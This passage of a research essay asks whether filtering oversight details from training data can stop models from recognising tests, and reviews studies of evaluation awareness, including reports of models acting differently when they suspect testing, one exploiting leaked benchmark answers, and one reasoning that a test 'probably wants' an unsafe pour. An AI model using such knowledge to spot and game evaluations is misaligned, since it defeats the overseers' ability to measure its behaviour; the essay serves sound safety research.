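*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. According to the paper, it is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly extensive filtering.

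When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their work on LessWrong, a reader asked whether the method would remain useful once models can rederive missing knowledge or keep learning during use. Someone replied that it would, because a model that first has to work through millions of tokens of virology needs far more compute than one that already knows the subject, and a developer can watch what it reads. The argument is fair, but it concerns a model that receives large amounts of virology in its prompt, which again is different from one that has to manage with general knowledge.

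### Is oversight a better case than biology?

Wei left open the possibility of filtering papers on AI control and other areas that have little dual-use information. Chen and colleagues had earlier suggested leaving out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage, so that a model can't pick them up through out-of-context reasoning.

The clearest difference is that overfiltering would do less harm with oversight details than with weapons knowledge. Broad filters for weapons knowledge remove biology and chemistry that doctors, students and drug companies use every day. Far fewer people need a model that knows how developers test other models, and the literature on this is much smaller. A developer could therefore filter it broadly, which seems to be why the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked. The developer would lose some of the model's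 help with safety research, unless it kept a separate model for that.

But a developer who takes this advice is no longer practising partial exclusion, because a broader filter removes more alignment concepts along with the details. The evidence that overfiltering does little harm is therefore an argument for removing the whole literature on oversight, which is closer to what Millidge first proposed. The biology trials offer less support for removing only the details.

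Narrow filtering might still work better for oversight than for weapons, because a model can infer much less about a particular script or pass mark from general ideas about testing than it can about a weapon from chemistry. If Anthropic's narrow filter had small effects because its models could work out the specifics from general science, that problem should be milder for oversight. But if the effects were small because the filter missed too many documents, oversight details would be no easier to filter out.

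Filtering out oversight details could well be harder than filtering out dual-use biology. *Deep Ignorance* could start from a list of terms because dual-use biology has a distinctive vocabulary. The researchers kept only terms for which at least 40 percent of occurrences were in target papers. People write about oversight in ordinary words such as "test", "scenario" and "score", which also appear in schoolbooks and software manuals. Even when a published test has an unusual name that is easy to search for, casual descriptions of it are harder to find.

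Anthropic's threshold for weapons-related ability is also unusually strict, as one commenter on Wei's account argued. The commenter said the company had already filtered some of the data for Claude Opus 4 to meet the threshold and still couldn't show conclusively that the model was below it. A filter can considerably reduce a model's ability and still leave developers unable to show that.

A filter that fails at that threshold for weapons could still be useful for oversight. A determined person seeking weapons information can paste in documents, rephrase the question and try again, and the developer has to worry about the one attempt that succeeds. No outsider is supplying the missing information about oversight, although a model with web access may find it itself. A filter that only left gaps in a model's knowledge of its tests could therefore be useful, but how useful depends on whether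 those gaps affect what the model does.

O'Brien and his co-authors pretrained models without information relevant to subverting oversight. This eases the worry that the subject might be too entangled with other training material to remove at all, but it doesn't show what a more capable model could work out from the material that remains.

*Deep Ignorance* also gives a reason to expect filtering to work better on some parts of oversight knowledge than on others. Filtering had worked for biology, but other teams had found that removing toxic text didn't reliably make models behave better. To find out why, the researchers tested two smaller models from one of those teams. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to corrupt with a few examples in the prompt. The researchers' explanation is that filtering works for precise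 facts that come from a few documents, but not for tendencies a model can show without any specific knowledge, such as a rude tone or a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

A honeypot's script is a precise fact of this kind, but a model's general readiness to suspect that it is being tested may be more like a tendency. If so, removing the scripts from the training data would do little to change it.

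## How well do frontier models recognise that they are being tested?

Supporters of the objection can cite a growing number of studies in which models recognise tests. If a model already notices when someone is testing it, it may seem too late to hide descriptions of tests.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. Some ask a model directly whether a conversation comes from a test. Others count how often the model writes, without being asked, that it may be in a test, or look for signs of this awareness in its activations. These methods give very different results, even for the same model.

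### A thousand transcripts

The first large study was *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models of the time whether each transcript came from a test. The study therefore measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would suspect one on their own.

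The usual score for this task is the AUROC. Pick one test transcript and one real transcript at random. Then

AUROC = P(the model rates the test as more test-like) + ½ × P(the model rates them equally)

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest scores in the 2025 study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. A model that scores 0.83 puts roughly one pair in six in the wrong order. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model was still worse than people at the task.

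Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well and cheaply with GPT-4.1, then asked all the other models the same questions. A model could therefore get a low score because the questions' wording didn't suit it.

### EvalDetectBench

Li and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and the AI Security Institute, rebuilt the test for newer models. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and public chats. For benchmarks that involve tools, each model judged transcripts of its own work. They counted each answer as a vote:

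P(eval) = votes for "test" ÷ number of questions

If a model answers "test" to four of five questions about a transcript, the transcript's P(eval) is 0.8. P(eval) is the share of "test" answers, not the model's estimate of a probability.

To address the wording problem, the researchers wrote or borrowed 20 questions. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best. With 21,699 combinations, some would do well by luck, but on transcripts held back from the search, the chosen questions generally did as well as the old five or better. The change raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 across six leading models, with no gain for three of them.

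The judges' scores for real-use transcripts also depended on which AI model had written the replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations involving each of the six. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The model that wrote the replies explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. The differences shrank when the researchers replaced the original replies with the judges' own replies to the same users, so most of the effect came from the models' writing style.

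The researchers corrected for this by grouping the real-use transcripts by the company whose model wrote them and by whether they were chats or agentic work. They then partly adjusted each score towards what the judge would typically give its own company's transcripts:

harmonised = own mean + own spread × (score − group mean) ÷ group spread

corrected = 0.9 × score + 0.1 × harmonised

Suppose a judge gives a transcript 0.8, the group mean is 0.7, the judge's mean for its own company's transcripts is 0.5, and both spreads (standard deviations) are 0.2. The harmonised score is then 0.6 and the corrected score is 0.78. This change is small, but it can still reorder many transcripts because scores based on a handful of votes are often tied. The correction raised the AUROC of the six leading models by 0.03 to 0.07, bringing it close to what they scored when all the real-use transcripts came from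 their own company's models.

These are the scores before that correction:

| Model | Released | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 0.87 |
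| Four open-weight models | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.78–0.81 |

Each company's newer models did better than its older ones, although the Claude comparison is also between a small model and larger ones. More capable models than any of these have since been released, so the best models today may well score higher. The 0.89 and the 0.83 from 2025 come from different transcripts and questions, so comparing them doesn't measure progress.

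Li and colleagues also compared how recognisable 13 benchmarks were. P(eval), averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was above 0.83 on all of them. The lowest average was for Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model audits another through staged conversations. On Petri, 97 percent of Gemini's votes were for "test", compared with 91 percent of Claude's and 62 percent of GPT-5.4's.

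Those numbers are less impressive because the six models also answered "test" about half of the time when asked two of the questions about each other's real coding sessions. The models are fairly good at rating tests as more suspicious than real use, but they also suspect many ordinary conversations when someone raises the possibility of a test.

The answers also depended on what the question meant by a test. On a set of software-engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the interaction, and always did when asked about its origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks. When one office task openly mentioned assessment, Claude and Gemini treated that as decisive, while GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the practical nature of the work.

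Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on evaluation awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The question could also make a model more suspicious. If it does so equally for every transcript, the ranking of the transcripts stays the same and the AUROC isn't affected, but the effect may be stronger for some transcripts than others.

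### Recognising the format

A model can get these questions right without understanding much about testing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied what 37 open-weight models were reacting to. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than frontier models.

The best of 37 models, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714 on 500 of the chats from the 2025 study. People had scored 0.819 on the chats. Thirteen of the models weren't reliably better than chance.

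The researchers then used 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual messages. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, which had done fairly well on the chats, dropped to about 0.5. They recognised over 90 percent of the test prompts that looked like benchmark questions, but they also mistook nearly all of the real requests in that format for tests, so they were relying on the format rather than recognising the purpose.

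Nobody has run the same control on the models in EvalDetectBench. Their scores are higher and may depend less on format, since the benchmark's test transcripts include long pieces of agentic work that don't look like exam questions. But without that control, an AUROC can't show how much a model knows about oversight.

Training made more difference than model size. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because writing down two birth years before comparing them helped another model a lot.

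Nayan and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate test prompts from real ones. When the researchers reworded the prompts, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but the probe still scored at least 0.98. The activations therefore still contained the information, even though most of the model's answers were wrong. The study also compared six such measures across the models, and only one of the 15 possible pairs showed a significant correlation. Models that were better at recognising tests were less swayed by the framing of a harmful request.

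That framing experiment also shows how hard it is to tell what a model is responding to. The models complied with 18.0 percent of harmful requests when the researchers added nothing to the prompt, 13.2 percent when the prompt said a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when it said the situation was real. Compliance fell with either statement, so the models' caution wasn't specific to tests.

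### What models represent and what they write

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal signals of six open-weight models (7 to 49 billion parameters) with what the models write. To find the internal signal, they averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of short prompts, where one prompt presented the conversation as real and the other as a test. At the best layer, the same difference separated ordinary chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, although at some other layers it did worse than chance.

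For the written signal, each model answered each of 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times, and GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9 percent of every model's answers scored 0. Most of the rest scored 1, for a weak or ambiguous sign. No more than 0.2 percent of any model's answers showed explicit awareness.

The two signals were only weakly related on individual questions. Their rank correlation never rose above 0.19, and their mutual information, the measure used earlier for how much a purpose reveals about details, stayed below 0.06 bits. This is partly because a rating that is nearly always 0 leaves little to predict. But even for Olmo3-32B, whose ratings varied most, the internal signal could account for at most about a sixth of the uncertainty in its ratings.

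The internal signal had some influence on what the models wrote. When the researchers pushed the activations of four of the models towards the "test" side, the models wrote about being tested more often, and average ratings rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. So a model whose reasoning doesn't mention being tested may still represent the difference between tests and real use.

Heidari and colleagues could also test versions of the Olmo models from earlier in training. The internal difference was already present after pretraining and became clearer with the first round of further training. They couldn't identify which pretraining documents it came from, so the result doesn't show whether a filter would have prevented it.

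### Rates in system cards

System cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety, now often discuss evaluation awareness. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic counted how often the model said it suspected a test, and Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 percent over the course of training. An outside team tested whether the finished model would covertly pursue its own aims. According to the speaker in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the model voiced suspicion 54 percent of the time on a strict count and 80 percent on a looser one. The strict count excluded vague remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation. On a similarly strict count, OpenAI's older model o3 had mentioned a test only about 2 percent of the time.

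High rates of test recognition can make a test unusable. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

For later models, Anthropic has also used internal signals. Its researchers suppressed the activations associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated their behavioural tests. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misconduct, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. This might mean that the model behaves somewhat worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic also suggests another explanation. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse, so suppressing that suspicion would also make it worse at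 spotting real ones.

Anthropic reports that in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.2's internal signals showed that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. This is the highest of the company's recent figures, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong user cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, a judge scores it from 1 to 10, and only scores of 6 or more count. A transcript in which the model recognises the test but doesn't change its behaviour would score below 6, so Mythos 5.2 may recognise more than 43 percent of the tests.

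The post mainly criticises the card for including almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model would add to the 43 percent whether suspecting a test made it more careful or less careful.

OpenAI and Google have been less specific about their newest models. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The statement gives no rate, and "signs" could cover both written and internal evidence. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes evaluation awareness in Google's model as "much higher", with mixed evidence on whether it affects the results. This is his reading of Google's safety report, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's measurements.

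Even exact rates usually aren't comparable. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and as Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. In Anthropic's audit, 43 percent of the transcripts counted as evaluation-aware. *SayDo* (2026), a study in which models control simulated robots, found no evidence of evaluation awareness in Fable 5.2's reasoning on hazardous tasks.

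The audit counted internal signals, while the robot study counted written suspicion, and a model can have the internal signals without writing down any suspicion. The robot researchers also had only summaries of Fable's reasoning, which could have left out a passing remark about a test. The situations differed too, so the model may have been less suspicious of the robot tasks. Both figures could therefore be correct, even though one could be used to call the model highly aware and the other to call it completely unaware.

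### A suspicion during a web search

Most of these studies either asked models about tests or placed them in situations that safety researchers had staged. In March 2026, Russell Coleman described a case from an ordinary test of ability in a post on Anthropic's engineering blog. While working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult questions that a model answers by searching the web, Claude Opus 4.6 came to suspect that it was being tested. Li and colleagues cite the case as an example of a model cheating by using its knowledge that a task is an evaluation.

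It isn't surprising that the model could recognise this benchmark. In EvalDetectBench, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified every BrowseComp transcript as a test, whichever question the researchers asked. The case also shows that a model can suspect a test without being asked.

It is harder to say how common this was. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic later lowered one of the model's BrowseComp scores from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, after better checks flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in an unintended way. When Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The count of 11 doesn't measure how often the model suspected a test, because a model can come across a leaked answer without suspecting anything, or suspect a test and go on searching honestly.

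### Suspicion in tests and in real use

The best evidence on whether models can tell tests from real use while working comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across during a long task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

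According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote, without being asked, that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases, depending on the model. They also wrongly wrote this in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

False alarms matter because tests are rare compared with real use. As an illustration, take the middle of each range, about 70 and 14 percent, and suppose that 1 in 100 tasks is a test. Then

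P(test | suspicion) = (0.70 × 0.01) ÷ (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.14 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05

Only about 1 suspicion in 20 would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it compares one test with one real case regardless of how rare tests are. Step 4 of the objection requires a model to behave differently in tests than in real use, but a model that acted on every suspicion would mostly do so in real use.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that the models behaved worse in the test than in real use, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower. The usual worry is that models will behave better when tested. The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden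 in the material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

An experiment supports this explanation. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its behaviour. Telling it the correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

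In the robot study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed the more familiar pattern of behaving more safely when it suspected a test. It acted unsafely in 24 percent of those episodes and 39 percent of the others. But suspicion didn't always prevent unsafe actions there either. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right response might be to refuse. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

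OpenAI expects models to keep getting better at recognising tests. Its *How we measure alignment* says that more capable models are better at noticing signs that a test is artificial, and that one that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI still found its test useful for comparing models, because models that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

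## Does recognising a test show that a model could have inferred its form unaided?

A model that recognises a test can see the test. To infer a test's form unaided, it would have to work out what the test looks like before seeing it, using only the training data left after filtering. Li and colleagues' scores measure recognition, so they support the objection only if a model that can recognise a test could also have predicted its form.

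A clerk in the hardware shop who looks at the man with the kettle and thinks he must be from head office has recognised a tester. To rederive the test, she would have had to write his script the week before. Many clerks could sometimes spot a tester, but very few could write the script. Being able to write it also doesn't guarantee spotting the tester, since a retired manager who wrote such scripts for years might serve a well-briefed tester without noticing.

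### How far a single clue goes

Bayes' rule shows why recognition takes so little knowledge. It gives the odds that an interaction is a test once the model has noticed some cue:

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | test) ÷ P(cue | real use)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of a model's interactions are tests. The odds of a test are then 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the model notices a cue that is six times as likely in a test as in real use, the odds rise to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 percent.

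The model now rates a test as more likely than not, but this required no knowledge of the particular test, such as who wrote it, what counts as a failure or how the scenario continues. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. Real cues overlap, so a second would usually add less.

"Is this a test?" is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit of information. In the entropy example, a clerk who knew only the purpose of the shop's test, with its ten extra choices, still faced 14 bits of uncertainty about the details. She doesn't have to guess them once the man is standing at her counter, because she can see the kettle. Similarly, a model that recognises a staged scenario reads most of it in the prompt, where the developer has supplied it, much as the user supplied the definition of a tiger.

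Models can recognise a test but mistake its purpose. Some did in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison at OpenAI, even though they could see the whole task. Predicting the task in advance would surely be harder.

Removing oversight details from training data could be pointless if a model can recognise tests as they arrive, because it then has no need to predict them. This is a good objection, but it differs from the argument about rederivation because it doesn't depend on whether models can infer the removed details. To judge it, we need to know where the ability to recognise tests comes from. In the Bayes example, the model had to learn somewhere that the cue is six times as common in tests.

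### Three possible sources

A model could learn what tests look like from documents about evaluations, such as papers, blog posts and news reports in its pretraining corpus. It could also learn this from experience, because developers train models on many tasks that resemble tests. Or it could infer a test's form from the purpose of testing, by working out what a developer would want to find out and what an interaction designed for that would look like.

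Imagine a clever shop clerk who has served dozens of testers and reads an online forum where shop staff swap stories about them. When she spots a tester, we can't tell whether she relied on the forum, her experience or her cleverness, so we can't conclude that a clever clerk would have spotted one on her first day without the forum.

Like this clerk, frontier models have had the documents and the practice, and they reason well. The objection holds only if reasoning from purpose is enough without operational details from the other two sources. Frontier models' recognition scores can't show that, however high they are. Studies that vary one source at a time are more informative, but few exist.

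### Reading about tests

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents they had generated. They were building a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have some property so they can study it. The 164,470 documents, about 90 million tokens, describe a fictional company called Guild AI, whose X100 models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe somebody is evaluating them.

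After fine-tuning on the documents, Qwen3.5-27B itself began to use the symbol when it judged a prompt to be a test. It also wrote at length about whether it was being tested, so the researchers trained it further to leave that out of its reasoning.

The documents clearly taught the model a new response to being tested, but they don't seem to have taught it how to recognise tests. When the researchers told the finished model that it was an X100 but not whether it was in a test, it used the symbol on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, the broad exam. The original model already tended to remark that such questions came from a test. On a set of staged scenarios about misconduct, which are also tests, the finished model used the symbol only 0.2 percent of the time. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that it relied on the same signs as the original model.

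This supports only a limited conclusion, for two reasons. The later training used benchmark answers that already contained the symbol, which could have strengthened the model's existing habits. The documents also described how a fictional model reacts to tests and were not meant to teach how tests work, so better recognition would have been surprising.

In a smaller experiment posted on LessWrong, a researcher tried that more directly. The researcher had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 417 documents describing evaluation, ordinary use and the prompts typical of each, then fine-tuned five models on them, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. None became significantly better at saying whether a prompt came from a test. GPT-4o did become significantly better at acting on the difference, which it had been poor at before, and one Llama model improved on one version of that task. The researcher suspected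 that the documents had mostly brought out an ability GPT-4o already had.

The same researcher then trained models on real papers, including the ones that introduced the benchmarks from which the test prompts came. These papers are much closer to operational details, but training on them had no effect or made the models slightly worse at recognising tests. Papers about tests may contribute little to recognition, which would weaken the case for partial exclusion, but this result is weak evidence for that because the models had probably seen the papers during pretraining. The experiment measured the effect of training on them again, which is a poor guide to how a model would behave if a filter had removed them from its training data entirely.

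Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study suggesting that models that learn how evaluations are designed may behave more safely in them, even if they never mention a test. If that holds up, documents about evaluations could influence behaviour without affecting counts of how often models say they suspect a test.

### Practice on scored tasks

The clearest result on experience comes from work that OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research published in September 2025. They compared early and late versions of an experimental OpenAI model from a long run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat whatever scores well. The early version wrote that it was being tested in 2 percent of cases, and the late version did so in 20.6 percent.

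Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes the run in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. The run included no safety training, and OpenAI never meant to release the model. The 20.6 percent is a strict count. Training two other models specifically not to deceive raised their rates only to about 5 percent.

Both versions of the experimental model came from the same run, so something in the later training caused the rise, not a difference in pretraining documents. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another talk published by FAR.AI, similarly reports that voiced awareness in Claude Opus 4.5 grew during training to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had changed its training procedure. The speaker takes this as a sign that the awareness emerges by itself rather than as an accident of a few badly designed training tasks.

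Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models, but the makers of Olmo 3 do. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) used these versions to track voiced awareness throughout training. They gave each version the same 444 safety prompts, mostly harmful requests, and sampled eight answers per prompt.

At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2 percent of Olmo's chains of thought mentioned a test. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the rate considerably because Olmo copied DeepSeek-R1, the model that had written them. In a sample of 6,735 safety prompts, 21 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers expressed suspicion of a test. The next stage trained Olmo to prefer some answers over others, and the rate fell sharply because only 8 percent of the preferred answers mentioned a test. Reinforcement learning then raised it again, by about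 half on average.

That last increase is the most interesting, because copying doesn't obviously explain it. Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't check what the model wrote during reinforcement learning, since the developer hasn't published those answers. They also warn that companies train frontier models quite differently.

The documents may have contributed something even if the rate after pretraining is low. A model fresh from pretraining is bad at reasoning in the expected format, and even at the end only 68 percent of its answers did so. The internal difference that Heidari and colleagues measured in Olmo models was also already present after pretraining. Fine-tuning then changed its direction somewhat, and it hardly moved after that. By their count, the share of the smaller Olmo model's answers that showed any sign of awareness rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent with fine-tuning. So pretraining seems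 to provide a rough distinction, and later training seems to sharpen it and get the model to write about it.

In terms of Bayes' rule, experience could teach a model which cues go with tests, or it could change the odds the model starts from. Nearly every task in reinforcement learning is scored, so a model that took its starting odds from there would suspect that almost everything was a test. If it began at 80 percent instead of 20, the same cue would raise its estimate to 96 percent. Hobbhahn says the late version of the experimental model was "very aggressively" aware in some cases, before it had looked at the task. That sounds more like high starting odds than careful inference from evidence.

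This evidence doesn't separate the effects of experience from those of reasoning. Reinforcement learning also makes models better at reasoning, and a model that thinks more has more chances to mention a test. The training could also teach a model to use what it read in pretraining. The rise to 20.6 percent shows that later training matters a great deal for a model that has already been trained on the documents, but not what the same training would do to a model that hasn't.

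A pretraining filter would leave both the scored tasks and DeepSeek's suspicious answers in place, which is a problem for the objection. A filtered model might therefore still become good at recognising tests. Its developer would have reason to be disappointed, but the model wouldn't have rederived anything from alignment concepts.

### The missing experiment

A developer could test whether reasoning from purpose is enough by using the same matched pair that would test the strong and weak conclusions, one model trained with the operational details of oversight and one trained without them. The developer would ask each model how somebody would probably test and monitor a model like it, then compare the answers with the details that the filter removed, rather than comparing how the two models behave.

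A third model, trained without the concepts either, would show how much anyone could guess from ordinary knowledge of exams and audits. The result could be a single fraction:

share rederived = (filtered score − baseline score) ÷ (unfiltered score − baseline score)

If, to use invented numbers, the third model scored 20 percent, the filtered model 35 percent and the unfiltered model 80 percent, the filtered model would have recovered by inference 15 of the 60 percentage points gained from having the details, or a quarter. The developer would have to calculate this fraction separately for the general form of a test and for particular instances, because it could well be close to 1 for the general form and close to 0 for the instances.

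Asking the models both before and after reinforcement learning would also help. Any improvement would suggest that the gain came from training after the filter, and the developer could then check whether practice on tests or better reasoning produced it.

The developer would have to ask directly instead of waiting for the models to bring it up. The AI Security Institute compared two Claude models this way, according to figures that Donnelly and colleagues quote. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned a test unasked only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent. Counting only spontaneous remarks would have wrongly suggested that recognition had fallen. Step 3 also requires a model to make the inference without prompting, so a full experiment needs both measurements.

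### Yang's trial

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known result from a model and testing whether the model can find it again, a procedure that could serve as a template. The aim is to learn whether language models can make scientific discoveries or only recombine what they have read.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a target result T and list its "forget-closure". This includes every direct statement of T, paraphrases, intermediate results that entail it, and chains of facts that lead to it indirectly.
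2. Unlearn the whole closure, then check for leaks. The checks include rephrased and indirect questions, a search of the model's activations for traces of T, and attempts to bring the knowledge back with a little fine-tuning.
3. Give the model only permitted axioms and tools, and ask it to derive T in a form that something outside the model can verify, such as a proof-checking program.

A success counts only if the model didn't use leaked material. Yang also wants to confirm that the model still has its other abilities, since losing them might itself cause it to fail. The paper is a proposal and contains no results.

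The forget-closure resembles the sets of facts that a developer must remove for deep unlearning. For oversight, it would include much of the same material, such as the description of a test, results tables that reveal it, news reports and post-mortems. The alignment concepts would be the permitted axioms. They can stay outside the closure because they make certain forms of test likely without entailing any of them. The outcome depends heavily on what the closure includes. If it includes general descriptions of staged tests, the experiment tests whether a model can reinvent the honeypot. Leaving those descriptions in the training data and removing only scripts and pass marks would test something much harder for the model and closer to partial exclusion.

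Verifying a model's answers would be messier than in mathematics, because no proof checker can decide whether a nearly correct answer counts as correct. The experimenters would have an answer key, though, because they know what they removed. They would have to keep it off the web, or the next model might be trained on it.

As of late 2026, no published study has come to light that runs this experiment on knowledge of oversight, comparing what models with and without operational details can predict about how people test them. A developer may have run one privately, and a small study could easily have escaped notice.

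### Reinventing algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried Yang's idea on another subject in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and used unlearning to stop three models from recalling each one. They then gave the models programming problems with time limits that required an efficient method.

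The setup is a fair analogy for inferring form from purpose, because the problem states what the program must achieve and how fast, and the model has to come up with the method. The models could run their code and try again, using feedback from a copy of themselves on what had gone wrong. They made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table gives the average success rate.

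| Model after unlearning | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, the three models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms between them, all from the 12 with lower difficulty ratings. No model recovered any of the other nine, which included the six hardest. All three models found Kadane's algorithm, a short method for finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum, in more than 80 percent of attempts. None recovered the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm for searching text, which Yang had suggested for a first trial, without a hint.

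The two Qwen models are the same size, but the one that reasons before answering did far better. That supports the earlier suspicion that experiments without step-by-step reasoning underestimate what a model can work out.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an unlearned model isn't equivalent to one that never saw the material. Some knowledge remains, so they treat their recovery rates as a rough upper limit. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still revealed some knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm on more than a quarter of the questions designed to check for it, and it "reinvented" that algorithm in 55.5 percent of attempts. At least some of those successes wouldn't count under Yang's rules. The recovery rates could also be too low, because unlearning did some damage to the models. Gemma's average score on a mathematics contest fell from 82.2 to 68.0 percent. Most of the models' coding ability seems to have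 survived, though, since they did well once someone had explained the method.

In another experiment, the researchers left the knowledge of four reasoning models intact, including two with about 30 billion parameters, and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. The success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points on average. Apparently a good deal of what looked like problem-solving depended on retrieving a familiar solution by its name. Similarly, when a frontier model seems to work out how a developer would test it, its reasoning may be partly an inference from purpose, but the important step may come from a paper it has read.

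How far this applies to oversight depends on the level of detail. The general form of a staged test is probably more like Kadane's algorithm than like the hard cases. A particular script is unlike any of the 20. The models could check their programs against the problem, and any fast, correct program would pass, but a model guessing at a script has nothing to check its guess against.

### Would the existing filtered models do?

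Unlearning leaves traces of the removed material, so models that never trained on it would make a better test. Tice and colleagues trained some such models, with 6.9 billion parameters, for *Alignment Pretraining*. For the filtered model, they used lists of terms to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, including those in science fiction. The lists flagged 9.3 percent of the main pretraining data. The researchers repeated other documents to make up the difference, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text.

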